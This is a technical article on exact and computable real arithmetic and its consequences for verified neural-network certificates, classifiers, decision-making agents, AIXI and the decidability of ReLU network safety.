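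The unverified program, by Leino and colleagues, can make L too small because it estimates spectral norms with power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. It also had a bug that made the estimates for small weights even lower. For a layer with a single weight of 10^-5, it returned 9.43 × 10^-6.

Tobler and colleagues exploited the bug by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer of an MNIST network and doubling those in the next. The true Lipschitz constants barely changed, but the program's estimates fell sharply. The program certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58, but the researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images.

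For square roots, Tobler and colleagues use Heron's method, which replaces an estimate r of √x by (r + x/r)/2. If the first estimate is too high, all later ones are at least √x. For √2, starting from 2, the estimates are 3/2, 17/12 and 577/408. Dividing x by an upper bound gives a lower bound, so

816/577 < √2 < 577/408.

The Dafny program stops when a step changes the estimate by at most 10^-11, so its bound is loose when the numbers are very small. In one test, a network's only weights were 2^-126 and −2^-126, so its true Lipschitz constant was about 2.4 × 10^-38. The Dafny program returned a safe but far too high bound of 7.3 × 10^-12, roughly what 37 halvings of the starting value 1 would give. The program by Leino and colleagues rounded the constant to zero and certified every output at every radius.

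For the exponential of a positive number, cutting off the power series gives a lower bound, because all the missing terms are positive. An upper bound needs an allowance for those terms. Stopping the series for e after 1/24 gives 65/24, and the missing terms add up to less than 1/100, so

65/24 < e < 1631/600.

For larger inputs, a program can halve the input several times, bound the exponential of the smaller number and then square the bounds once for each halving. Each squaring would double the length of the fractions, so the program should shorten them each time, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

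A lower bound on the exponential gives an upper bound on the logarithm, and vice versa. To prove that ln 2 is less than 0.7, it is enough to show that e^0.7 is greater than 2, and the first four terms of its series already add up to 2.002. Division also reverses the direction of a bound, so an upper bound on the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), needs a lower bound on e^(−x).

TorchLean, the Lean system by George and colleagues, can take bounds on such functions from outside software similar to the numerical libraries Arb and FLINT. It treats that software as an explicit boundary of the formal proof.

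### Adding the network's rounding to the certificate

Exact checking does not prevent the deployed network from behaving differently from the verified one, because the deployed network rounds its results. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge this, and Murray's counterexamples to their certifier confirm it. To cover the deployed network, the inequalities being checked must include its rounding errors.

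In the small network above, suppose that rounding changes the weighted sums for b and y by at most δ each. The two inequalities that describe those sums become

y − 2b + a ≤ δ

b − x₂ + x₁ ≤ δ.

The old multipliers still cancel all the variables. The inactive case now gives 0 ≤ −4 + δ. In the active case, the multipliers are 1 for the first inequality and 2 for the second, so the sum is 0 ≤ −2 + 3δ. Both results are false when δ < 2/3, so the same certificate proves the claim for the rounded network. The value of δ has to come from an analysis of the deployed network's arithmetic, such as the γ_n bound together with a check for overflow.

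## Which comparisons between exact real numbers can a program decide?

A checker that uses rational numbers has to replace every square root and exponential with a rational bound, and its author must decide in advance how tight each bound should be. A program that uses computable reals can compute more digits whenever it needs them, so it can always reduce a rounding error further, but some comparisons never finish.

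### Arithmetic on approximations

The program for a computable real x takes a precision k and returns a rational number within 2^-k of x. The idea goes back to Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), which describes the computable numbers as those whose decimals are "calculable by finite means".

Decimals are awkward to calculate with. Suppose one program prints 0.333… and another prints 0.666…, and a third has to print their sum. The first digit of the third program's output depends on whether the sum is below 1. After a million digits, the sum could still turn out slightly below or above 1, so the third program may wait forever. In a correction published in 1937, Turing switched to an encoding with overlapping ranges, which avoids this problem. Rational approximations avoid it too, because the program can return 1, which is close enough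 either way.

Adding two such numbers takes only two extra bits from each. For a product xy, a program also needs to know roughly how large the factors are. It first approximates both to within 1 and picks a whole number B that exceeds the size of each approximation by at least 2. If x′ and y′ are then within 2^-j of x and y, with j ≥ 0,

|xy − x′y′| ≤ |x| |y − y′| + |y′| |x − x′| ≤ 2B × 2^-j.

The program chooses j so that the right-hand side is at most 2^-k. For π × e, both first approximations can be 3, so B is 5 and four extra bits are enough.

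Division is different, because 1/y can be arbitrarily large when y is close to zero. Boehm (2020), in *Towards an API for the Real Numbers*, has the program approximate y more and more precisely until it has evidence that |y| ≥ 2^-p for some p. If y′ is within 2^-j of y and j is greater than p, then

|1/y − 1/y′| = |y − y′| / (|y| |y′|) ≤ 2^(2p + 1 − j),

so j = k + 2p + 1 is enough. A divisor near 2^-100 costs about 200 extra bits. If y is zero, the evidence never comes and the program runs forever.

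### Why no program can test equality

It would help to check whether y is zero before dividing, but no program can do this for all computable reals. Take any program M and define

x_M = 2^-n if M halts at step n, and x_M = 0 if M never halts.

For a program M, let x_M be 2^-n if M halts at step n, and 0 if M never halts. A program can approximate x_M to within 2^-k by running M for k steps. If M halts at step n, the program returns 2^-n. Otherwise it returns 0, which is off by at most 2^-(k+1). This always takes finite time, so x_M is a computable real whether or not M halts. But x_M is zero exactly when M never halts, so a program that could test whether any computable real equals zero could also decide whether any given program halts.

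No program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. The argument goes back to Turing's 1936 paper. Suppose a program H could decide this. Then we could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H outputs that D halts, and stops if H outputs that D runs forever. H's output is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption.

This rules out a single test that works for every computable real, but mathematicians can still settle individual cases. Suppose M searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes. Then x_M = 0 exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. A general equality test would settle the conjecture without using any facts about prime numbers.

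Some theoretical work assumes that exact comparisons are possible. In the Blum–Shub–Smale model, a machine can store any real number and compare two of them in one step. Park, Brauße and colleagues (2020), in *Foundation of Computer Algebra Analysis Systems*, point out that this makes the model more powerful than any actual computer. If the digits of one of the machine's constants listed which programs halt, the machine could extract that list by comparing numbers. An algorithm that is correct in this model may therefore have no working implementation.

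### What a program can confirm

A program that tries to confirm a < b can stop at the first k for which the approximations a_k and b_k satisfy

a_k + 2^-k < b_k − 2^-k.

If a < b, the program stops once 4 × 2^-k is less than b − a. For a gap of 2^-100, it needs at most 103 bits. To confirm that a ≠ b, the program searches in parallel for evidence that a < b and evidence that b < a.

| Claim | Can a program confirm it when true? | Can a program refute it when false? |
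|---|---|---|
| a < b | yes | no |
| a ≠ b | yes | no |
| a ≤ b | no | yes |
| a = b | no | yes |

The numbers x_M also show why a ≤ b and a = b are not semi-decidable. Since x_M is never negative, x_M ≤ 0 and x_M = 0 are each true exactly when M never halts. If a program could confirm either one whenever it was true, we could run that program alongside M. One of the two would eventually stop, and we would then know whether M halts.

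Programs can often avoid the comparison. The larger of a and b is a computable real because, if a program approximates each number to within 2^-k, the larger approximation is within 2^-k of the larger number, even when the program can't determine which number is larger. The absolute value of x is computable in the same way, whereas the instruction "if x < 0, return −x, otherwise return x" would run forever at x = 0. A classifier can't use this method because it has to output the class with the highest score, not just the score itself.

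Park and colleagues give comparisons a third value, "unknown", when the two numbers are equal. A program can store this value safely, but it never finishes if it branches on the value. Nor can it detect the value, since that would amount to an equality test. Their 2020 version also has a conditional that returns the common result if both branches give the same number. With it, an instruction that computes the absolute value by choosing between x and −x works at zero, where the two are equal.

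### Comparing with a tolerance

An approximate comparison can also be done without two parallel searches. Given a rational tolerance ε > 0, the program computes rational numbers a′ and b′ within ε/4 of a and b, and compares them exactly. If a′ ≤ b′, it returns "a < b + ε", which is true because

a ≤ a′ + ε/4 ≤ b′ + ε/4 ≤ b + ε/2 < b + ε.

If a′ > b′, it returns "a > b − ε", which is true because

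a ≥ a′ − ε/4 > b′ − ε/4 ≥ b − ε/2 > b − ε.

When both statements are true, the answer can depend on how the numbers are encoded. Suppose a and b are both zero and ε is 1. If the programs for a and b both always return 0, then a′ = b′ = 0 and the answer is "a < b + 1". If the program for a returns 2^-k instead, which is an equally valid encoding of zero, then a′ = 1/4 and the answer is "a > b − 1".

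A cleverer test would not remove this dependence. Fix b and suppose that a test always halts and that its answer depends only on the value of a. As a increases from b − 1 to b + 1, the answer has to switch somewhere. At the switching point, the test answers after reading finitely many approximations. If these approximations leave a little room for error, they are also valid for all numbers close enough to the switching point on either side, so the test has to give those numbers the same answer, which contradicts the assumption that the answer switches there.

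Two different answers can still lead to the same final number. Konečný, Steinberg and Thies use this in *Computable Analysis for Verified Exact Real Computation* (2020) to compute square roots for all x ≥ 0. They mainly use Heron's method, as Tobler and colleagues also did. For x between 1/4 and 2, starting from 1, the error after n steps is at most 2^-(2^n), so ten steps give about 300 correct digits. For other positive x, the program first multiplies or divides by a power of 4 to bring x into this range. Scaling doesn't work for zero, and the program can't test whether x is zero.

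To find √x to within 2^-i, the program instead makes an approximate comparison, which may return "small" only if x < 2^-2i and "large" only if x > 2^-(2i+1). If the result is "small", the program returns 0, which is accurate enough because √x is less than 2^-i. If the result is "large", x must be positive, so the program can scale x and use Heron's method. When x lies between the two thresholds, two encodings of it may lead to different branches, but both results are within 2^-i of √x. Konečný and colleagues proved the algorithm correct in Rocq.

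### Numbers that come from a formula

No formula made of the usual functions describes x_M for every M, so nobody can enter it on an ordinary calculator. When two numbers are given by such formulas, a program can often decide whether they are equal by using the formulas as well as the digits.

Algebraic numbers are the best-understood case. If the largest coefficient of an integer polynomial has absolute value H, every non-zero root has an absolute value of at least 1/(1 + H). For example, a program can work out from the formula √2 × √3 − √6 that its value is a root of x⁴ − 24x², so the value is either zero or at least 1/25 in size. Computing it to within 1/100 shows that it is smaller than 1/25, so it is exactly zero. A theorem by Alfred Tarski, restated in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026), covers such comparisons as a special case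 and also covers statements about all real numbers.

Exponentials and logarithms are harder, because nobody has proved a general bound of this kind for them. Boehm's example 1 − e^(−e^1000) differs from 1, but finding the difference numerically would take more digits than there are atoms in the universe. Short formulas can also give values that are almost equal, such as e^(π√163), which differs from an 18-digit integer by less than 10^(−12).

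Boehm reports that Richardson and Fitch largely solved this problem in 1994. Their algorithm determines whether a formula built from integers with arithmetic, roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions equals zero. It halts unless its input contains a counterexample to Schanuel's conjecture. In 2020, Boehm knew of no implementation.

Suppose the complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ are linearly independent over the rationals, which means that a sum of rational multiples of them is zero only if all the multipliers are zero. Schanuel's conjecture is that the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, e^z₁, …, e^zₙ then include at least n that satisfy no polynomial equation together, apart from the trivial 0 = 0. Roughly, this rules out unexpected coincidences between numbers and their exponentials. Kojelis and Lutz (2026), in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*,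 call it a famous open problem, and D'Aquino and Eterović (2026), in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, still treated it as unproved in November 2026.

The conjecture would settle some questions that look elementary. Applied to 1 and iπ, it implies that e + π is irrational, which was still unproved in June 2026 according to *Tail Criteria, No-Go Audits, and Apéry-Type Certificate Obstructions* (2026). Mathematicians do know that e + π and eπ can't both be algebraic, because then the roots of t² − (e + π)t + eπ, which are e and π, would be algebraic too, and neither is. Similarly, *Joint distribution of leftmost digits in positional notation and Schanuels's conjecture* (2026) lists it as a conjecture that the logarithms of different primes, such as ln 2 and ln 3, satisfy no polynomial equation together.

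Some formulas with exponentials are decidable without Schanuel's conjecture. By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, a sum c₁e^β₁ + … + cₙe^βₙ with algebraic c's and distinct algebraic β's is zero only if every c is zero. A program can therefore test whether such a sum is zero by combining terms with equal exponents and checking whether every coefficient is zero. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) avoids the conjecture in a planning problem with rational data, because the exponentials are all powers of e^(1/D) for one whole number D. Since e^(1/D) is not algebraic, it can't be a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients.

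| Numbers | a < b | a = b | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point, excluding NaN | decidable | decidable | none, for the stored values |
| Rational | decidable | decidable | none |
| Algebraic | decidable | decidable | none |
| Formulas with exp and log | decidable | decidable | Schanuel's conjecture |
| All computable reals | semi-decidable | not semi-decidable | none |

The floating-point answers are the least informative, since they apply only to the stored values. Park, Brauße and colleagues give an example by the computer scientist Jean-Michel Muller. It starts from a₀ = 11/2 and a₁ = 61/11 and continues with

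a_(m+1) = 111 − (1130 − 3000/a_(m−1))/a_m.

The exact terms are (6^(m+1) + 5^(m+1))/(6^m + 5^m), which approach 6. The terms computed in floating point approach 100, because rounding introduces a small error that grows at every step until it dominates. A program that checks whether the 30th term is below 50 gets the wrong answer with 64-bit floating point and the right answer with rationals.

### Boehm's design

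Boehm, who works at Google, wanted a number type for applications such as calculators, where users expect (√17)² to appear as 17. Google's earlier exact calculator displayed 17.000000, and users could scroll through zeros forever. To leave out the zeros, the calculator has to determine that the answer is exactly 17.

In the new design, each number is a rational multiplied by a computable real. Where possible, the program adds a label that describes the computable real exactly. The label can be 1, π, or a function of a rational r, such as √r, e^r, ln r, sin(πr) or arctan(r). The program simplifies special cases first, so it never uses the label sin(π/6), which equals 1/2. Boehm proves that every remaining label except 1 describes an irrational number. A non-zero number with such a label can't equal a rational, so comparing the two exactly always halts.

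Before comparing two numbers, a programmer can call the function isComparable, which returns true only if the comparison is safe. It returns true, for example, if both numbers have the same label, or if one is algebraic and the other is not. It can also determine whether two logarithms are rational multiples of each other by repeatedly dividing their arguments. If the labels are not enough, it compares the numbers approximately, which may show that they differ. If this does not show a difference, isComparable returns false, and the programmer can instead compare the numbers approximately with a chosen tolerance.

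The calculator now recognises that ln(e²) is 2 and that sin 65° − sin 115° is 0, but not that π² − π² is 0, because no label describes π². Boehm also considered labels for sums such as π + e, but they would be less useful because nobody knows whether π + e is rational.

Even a comparison that is certain to halt could take too long, so isComparable relies on two labels being independent only if at least one of the numbers is larger than 2^-5000. The calculator also calculates in the background and stops any calculation that takes too long. By 2020 it had more than 500 million installations, and Boehm reported no recent complaints about unnecessary zeros or slow answers. docs.rs' *realistic 0.8.1* documents a Rust implementation of the same design.

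### How fast is exact real computation?

Park and colleagues list six systems for exact real computation, including iRRAM, AERN and Ariadne. Lean also has a library called ComputableReal. Konečný and colleagues built their system in Rocq, using the Incone library, and automatically converted the verified algorithms into Haskell programs. They first stored each real as a program that returns rationals, but this was very slow, so their faster version uses a sequence of intervals that shrink towards the number.

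They compared it with iRRAM, a C++ system without machine-checked proofs, on the logistic map x_(n+1) = 3.75 xₙ(1 − xₙ), starting from 0.5. Small errors grow quickly in this calculation, so ordinary floating-point results soon become meaningless. The table gives the seconds each system took to compute 1,000 correct decimal digits on a 2015 laptop.

| Steps | Incone | iRRAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
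| 10,000 | 3.03 | 0.83 |
| 50,000 | 67.23 | 38.4 |

The gap was much larger for square roots. Incone took 91 seconds to compute 500,000 digits of √5, while iRRAM took less than 0.01 seconds. For speed, the Haskell programs also use Haskell's own integer arithmetic, which the Rocq proofs don't cover.

A simple version of the logistic map in C-CoRN, an older Rocq library, could compute only a few steps in a reasonable time. The formula uses xₙ twice, and if the program does not save the first result, it calculates xₙ from scratch both times. The work doubles at every step, so 30 steps take about a billion evaluations.

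Boehm timed shorter calculations by checking Java's floating-point functions against exact results. These checks need exact comparisons because the floating-point answer is sometimes exactly right, and comparing two equal numbers with plain computable reals would run forever. Each check took 3 microseconds for division, 47 for the exponential and 926 for the tangent. At a millisecond per check, testing a function on every 32-bit input would take about 1,200 hours on one processor core. That is practical for testing a library, but much slower than ordinary floating-point arithmetic, where the same core can perform billions of operations per second.

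The order of additions affects how precisely a program must compute the terms of a long sum. Each addition requires its inputs to two more bits than its result, so if a program adds numbers one at a time, the extra bits accumulate for the earliest terms. Boehm's program ran out of stack memory when it added the first 10,000 terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … this way. When it repeatedly split the terms into halves and added the sums of the halves, it produced 1,000 digits in 28 milliseconds. A neuron with 784 inputs would need 1,566 extra bits for its earliest terms if the program added the products one at a time, but only 20 if it used repeated splitting.

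## Can a classifier or an agent act on computable reals?

A calculator that can't settle a comparison can show a few unnecessary zeros, but a classifier has to output a class, and a robot has to move or stay put. Both turn real numbers into one of a few separate options. If a program does this for every real number, always halts, and gives an answer that depends only on the number's value, then it must give the same answer for every number.

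### Why the label can't change

This is because computable functions on the real numbers are continuous. As with the approximate comparison, the program outputs a label after reading finitely many approximations, and these can be loose enough to be valid for all nearby numbers too. Those numbers then get the same label, so the label cannot change from "stop" to "go" at any point.

*Computable decision making on the reals and other spaces* (Sherman, Sciarappa and colleagues, 2018) applies this to an autonomous car approaching a traffic light that has just turned yellow. The car has position x and speed v, and the junction runs from 0 to w. The program picks a constant acceleration, and when the light turns red T seconds later, the car must be either before 0 or past w. If the acceleration depended continuously on x and v, so would the final position, which couldn't jump from one side of the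 junction to the other. The car would have to stop before the junction in every case or clear it in every case. But a car far from the junction can't get through in time, and a car already past it can't get back. So no computable function gives a safe acceleration for every position and speed.

Sherman and colleagues describe a yes-or-no decision as two regions of inputs, one where the program can answer "yes" and one where it can answer "no". By the argument above, each region includes a little space around each of its points. The regions must cover all inputs for the program to always halt, and they must not overlap for it to be consistent. If the inputs form a line without gaps, two non-empty regions of this kind can't cover it without overlapping. A designer can therefore let the program give no answer at the boundary, let it give either answer in an overlap, or create gaps by rounding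 the input first.

### Giving no answer at the boundary

In *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, Crook, Morgan and colleagues define a classifier as a continuous function whose value is either one of finitely many classes or ⊥ (undefined), which stands for a program that runs forever. For example, a support vector machine divides the input space with a flat boundary, and gives a different class on each side and ⊥ on the boundary. A neural network whose scores add up to 1 can output a class once the program confirms that that class's score is above 0.5.

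The program can't print ⊥, since detecting the boundary would require an equality test. Adding a class for doubtful inputs doesn't help either. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) points out that this class is one more separate label, so it has the same problem.

Crook and colleagues then ask what a program can verify about such a classifier on a region A of inputs. In every case not listed in the table, the program runs forever.

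| Question | Answers "yes" if | Answers "no" if | A must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does some input get class n? | some input does | – | overt |
| Do all inputs get class n? | all of them do | – | compact |
| Is n the only class in A? | all inputs get n | some input gets another class | both |
| Do all inputs get the same class? | they all do | two inputs get different classes | both |

A set A is "overt" if a program can confirm that some point of A has a semi-decidable property whenever this is true, and "compact" if a program can confirm that all points of A have such a property whenever this is true. A box with rational corners is both. To find an input with class n, the program runs the classifier on all rational points of the box in parallel. To confirm that every input gets class n, it cuts the box into smaller and smaller pieces and runs the classifier on whole pieces until each one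 gets n.

Without these conditions, the searches can fail. Take a classifier that outputs "positive" for x > 0 and "negative" for x < 0, and let A be the set of numbers above 0 and up to 1. Every point of A gets "positive", but however finely the program cuts A, the piece next to 0 never gets an answer. A is not compact, because it lacks its endpoint 0. Now let A contain only 0, plus 1 if a certain program M never halts. This region is compact but not overt. A program can confirm that 1 is missing by running M until M halts, but it can't confirm that 1 is present, so it can't always confirm that some point of A is above 1/2.

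One example is a detector for attacks that flood a server with traffic. If A consists of data that indicate an attack, any input in A classified as "no attack" is a false negative. A program can find such an input whenever one exists.

They also treat adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that change its class. Given an input x and a radius r, a program can confirm that all inputs within r of x get the same class, or that two of them get different classes. This works in any space where every closed ball is compact, including the usual space of images with real-valued pixels. The program runs forever if the ball contains unclassified inputs but no two different classes, as when the ball touches the boundary without crossing it. If the nearest unclassified input lies right next to another class, a program can also compute the distance to that class to any precision, by trying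 larger and smaller radii.

Similar results hold for training. A program can check whether adding one example to the training data could change the class of x, as long as the space of possible inputs is compact and overt. It can also check the effect of adding up to N examples that all lie at least a chosen distance from x. Both checks can run forever if x is unclassified for some version of the data. Crook and colleagues do not intend these procedures for practical use and make no claims about their speed.

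*On Computable Learning of Continuous Features* (Ackerman, Asilis and colleagues, 2021) instead requires a classifier to answer on every input. Such a classifier would have to be constant on the real line, but on some other spaces it can give different answers for different inputs. One of the paper's examples is the space of irrational numbers, where a program can always tell whether an input is above 1/2 because no input equals 1/2.

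Whether it is acceptable for a program to run forever depends on what the machine does in the meantime. Böck, Boche and Fitzek (2025), in *Continuously Ordered Hierarchies of Algorithmic Information in Digital Twinning and Signal Processing*, distinguish GO checks, which may halt only if a safety condition holds, from NO-GO checks, which must halt whenever a dangerous condition holds. A robot, unlike a moving car, could stand still until a GO check confirms that all other robots are more than a minimum distance away. If another robot is at exactly the minimum distance, the first robot waits forever, which is safe but not useful.

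### Allowing either answer in an overlap

For the car, Sherman and colleagues use two options that are both safe over a range of positions. The program calculates the acceleration that takes the car a small distance ε past the junction by the time the light turns red, and the braking that stops it ε before the junction:

a_go = max(0, 2(w + ε − x − vT)/T²)

a_stop = v²/(2(x + ε)), for x < −ε.

The value of a_stop is negative because x + ε is negative. The program checks in parallel whether a_go is below the car's maximum acceleration and whether a_stop is within its braking limit. Both checks are semi-decidable, and the program acts on the first one that succeeds.

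For example, suppose the junction is 10 metres long, ε is 1 metre, the yellow light lasts 3 seconds, and the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at up to 5 m/s². At 15 m/s, the car can get through from any position less than 47.5 metres before the junction, and it can stop from any position more than 23.5 metres before it. In the 24 metres between, both options are safe. The program could therefore measure the distance to within 10 metres, go if the reading is below 35.5 metres, and stop otherwise. With these figures, the car can either get through or stop from every position at all speeds up to about 30 m/s.

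The program that Sherman and colleagues print leaves out the condition x < −ε. Without it, the program could accept a "braking" value of +0.5 m/s² for a car entering the junction at 1 m/s, and the car would still be 5.25 metres into the junction when the light turns red. Adding the condition fixes this, and the two options still cover every position.

The answer in the overlap can depend on how the program receives x and v, so running the same test twice can give two different answers. Sherman and colleagues prove that some ordinary rules of logic then fail. For example, "A or not A" can come out false if the program tests A separately for each half. A controller should therefore make the decision once and store it. A car that repeated the test several times a second could brake for a while, then accelerate, and end up where neither option is safe.

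### Rounding the input first

Rounding puts gaps between the possible inputs. Boche and colleagues prove that on a real-valued input space without gaps, only constant classifiers are computable. If the two classes are the intervals (0, 1) and (2, 3) and no other inputs occur, comparing the input with 1.5 always works. Some classes at distance zero can also be separated. For the intervals (0, 1) and (1, 2), a comparison with 1 always halts if 1 itself can't occur as an input. The paper's statement that no program can separate two classes at distance zero is therefore too strong.

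If the inputs are integers within fixed limits, every classifier is computable, because there are only finitely many inputs and a program could store the right answer for each. This guarantees very little in practice, since there are about 10^1888 possible 28-by-28 images with 256 grey levels, and someone would still have to find the right answers.

Rounding also changes the problem. Suppose the correct answer is "go" for x ≥ 0.3 and "stop" otherwise, and the program first rounds x to the nearest integer. It then wrongly answers "stop" for all x from 0.3 to 0.5, and to determine whether x is in that range, a program would have to compare x exactly with 0.3. Boche and colleagues prove that the same difficulty arises for every non-computable function on the real line. No program can decide for every x whether rounding has changed the result by less than a given small amount.

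They conclude from a related theorem that digital hardware can't run the kind of system that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel have envisaged, which recognises when it can't solve a task and asks a human for help. The theorem is that if no program can compute a classifier on an input space without gaps, then no program can approximate it and also flag exactly those inputs on which the approximation is wrong. But this rules out only an exact flag. If a program can compute an input's distance from the boundary, an approximate comparison can show either that the distance is above ε/2 or that it is below ε, and the program can ask for help in the second case. It will sometimes ask unnecessarily, but it will never act on an input on the boundary.

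Training follows the same pattern. Boche and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recover every real-valued network exactly from a fixed number of examples, even well-chosen ones. But an algorithm can find a network that matches the training data to within any chosen error, and if the weights and data are integers, it can match the data exactly.

### Choosing between two rewards

An agent that maximises expected reward has to compare real numbers too. Suppose it has two actions whose expected rewards, a and b, are computable reals. No program can find a best action in every case, even though it doesn't have to test whether a and b are equal, because either action is fine if they are.

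Suppose a program P could take programs for any two computable rewards and always pick an action with the highest reward. We can write two reward programs that run P on themselves, using the same kind of self-reference as the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. If P halts at step n and picks the first action, that action is worth 0 and the other is worth 2^-n. If P picks the second action, the values are swapped. Both rewards are computable, because a program can approximate them to within 2^-k by running P for k steps and returning 0 if P has not yet halted. But P picks the worse action for these rewards, so it can't exist.

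P's mistake causes a loss of only 2^-n, and an agent that accepts a small loss can avoid the problem. For a tolerance ε > 0, the approximate comparison always halts with one of two true statements.

- If it returns "a < b + ε", the agent takes the second action, and the first would have earned less than ε more.
- If it returns "a > b − ε", the agent takes the first action, and the second would have earned less than ε more.

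The chosen action is therefore always within ε of the best. With more than two actions, the program can approximate every reward with an error of less than ε/2 and take the action with the highest approximation. If there are infinitely many actions, there may be no best one, but if at least one has a reward above some target, a program can find such an action by testing them all in parallel. *Formalizing Hyperspaces and Operations on Subsets of Polish Spaces* (2024) includes this kind of search as an axiom in a formal theory of exact real computation.

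### From single choices to policies

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies policies, which specify an action for every possible history of actions and observations. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is always less than ε below the maximum.

Leike and Hutter prove that a program can follow an ε-optimal policy if the agent has a computable model of its environment, the environment never ends, and the discounting of later rewards is computable. The program first ignores the distant future. If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, everything after the first 528 steps has less than 0.5% of the total weight. The program can then approximate the value of each action and choose the one with the highest approximate value.

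With this discount, an agent that loses up to ε at every step could lose 100ε in total. Leike and Hutter's proof uses the same tolerance at every step, so it keeps the loss from each choice within ε, but not the loss from the whole policy. With a tolerance of ε/2^t at step t, the losses would add up to at most ε.

An exactly optimal policy in the same setting is only limit computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one but can't always tell when it has settled. With two actions, the program can start with the first and switch if it finds evidence that the second is strictly better. If the two are equally good, it searches forever.

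AIXI is Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent that doesn't know its environment. It gives a positive weight to every environment in a very large class, which includes all computable ones. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI isn't computable. If it were, a computable environment could simulate it and give no reward as long as AIXI acted as predicted, but give the maximum reward forever once AIXI did anything else. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from acting as predicted. Because it gives this environment a positive weight, it would eventually expect more from a different action. This is a contradiction, since AIXI always chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

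Accepting a loss of ε makes AIXI easier to approximate but not computable in general. Leike and Hutter show that a version of AIXI has a limit-computable ε-optimal policy, whereas their method for exact optimality also needs an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. But for some choices of weights, even a policy within 1/9 of the optimum could be used to solve the halting problem. The tolerance removes the difficulty of detecting ties, but the agent must still learn about an unknown environment. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the same classification for AIXI.

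### Do finite digits solve the problem?

Physical machines receive only finitely many digits. A controller with stored numbers won't run forever because of an equality test, and a deterministic program gives the same answer whenever it receives the same digits. These limits might therefore seem not to matter in practice.

But the digits come from a sensor, which also has to select one of a set of separate values. When the distance is almost halfway between two possible readings, the sensor may return either one. Two identical sensors can then give different readings for the same car, and if the readings are on opposite sides of a threshold, one program stops and the other goes. More digits shrink the range of affected distances but do not eliminate it.

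Finite digits can make a problem unsolvable. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, discuss methods that reconstruct images or signals from measurements. These reconstruction problems are solvable in the Blum–Shub–Smale model, where machines work with exact real numbers. If the machines receive only approximations, no algorithm can guarantee arbitrarily accurate answers for all inputs.

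The mismatch between exact and floating-point arithmetic affects GO checks too. Böck and colleagues point out that a proof that a check is correct on an ideal machine doesn't carry over to a floating-point version. A proof about a program that works on approximations with guaranteed error bounds avoids this problem. The proof must also cover sensor error, since the program can only guarantee results for the values it receives.

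Arbitrary behaviour near the boundary does no harm if both answers are acceptable there. The car in the example has a 24-metre range in which it can safely either stop or go, so an error of a few centimetres makes no difference if the program puts its threshold near the middle. The robot that Teuber and colleagues describe has no such range at the wall if it can't reverse, however many digits its controller uses.

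## Is the safety of a real-number network decidable?

A safety claim covers every input in a region, so a program can't settle it just by comparing two computed numbers. Whether any program can always settle such claims depends mainly on the activation functions. Safety is decidable for ReLU networks. Whether it is decidable for networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons is an open question, and it can be undecidable if a network can apply the sine function to arbitrarily large numbers. This applies to real-number networks with rational weights, and "decidable" puts no limit on how long the program may take.

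### Tarski's theorem

Alfred Tarski proved that a program can decide the truth of any statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons, the constants 0 and 1, logical words such as "and" and "not", and the quantifiers "for every real x" and "there is a real x".

The proof removes the quantifiers one at a time. For example, there is a real x with x² + bx + 1 = 0 exactly when b² ≥ 4, a condition that doesn't contain x. So the statement "for every b there is an x with x² + bx + 1 = 0" becomes "for every b, b² ≥ 4". Removing b in the same way leaves a statement about specific numbers, which a program can check. Here the statement is false, because b = 0 is a counterexample. Tarski showed that this elimination always works for real numbers. It doesn't work for whole numbers, where the corresponding statements are undecidable.

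Since ReLU needs only a comparison with zero, a safety claim about a ReLU network is a statement of this kind, as long as the property itself uses only these operations. But general methods for deciding such statements are slow. The best-known one, published by George Collins in 1975, can take time that grows like 2^(2^n) for n variables. Checking a ReLU network doesn't require it, because the safety question splits into linear problems.

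### A two-neuron example

For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(2x − 1), and the output y = a − b. The claim is that y never exceeds 1/2. Each hidden neuron is either active or inactive, so there are four cases.

| Active neurons | Possible inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2 | x | 1/2 |
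| b only | none | – | – |
| both | 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1 − x | 1/2 |

The claim is true, but its margin is zero at x = 1/2. A program can still prove it because each case is a linear problem with rational coefficients, which the program can solve exactly.

A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2^n cases, each a linear problem. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying such networks is NP-complete. Finding a counterexample to a false claim is hard, but a short one always exists. If the claim is false, at least one of the linear problems has a solution, and solvable linear problems with rational coefficients have solutions whose numerators and denominators are not too long.

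To see why it is hard, consider a standard NP-complete puzzle, in which the task is to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. A typical condition is "p or q or not r". A ReLU network can encode the puzzle with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For inputs between 0 and 1, the sum

ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x)

equals 1/2 only if x is 0 or 1. For the condition above, the network computes

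ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)),

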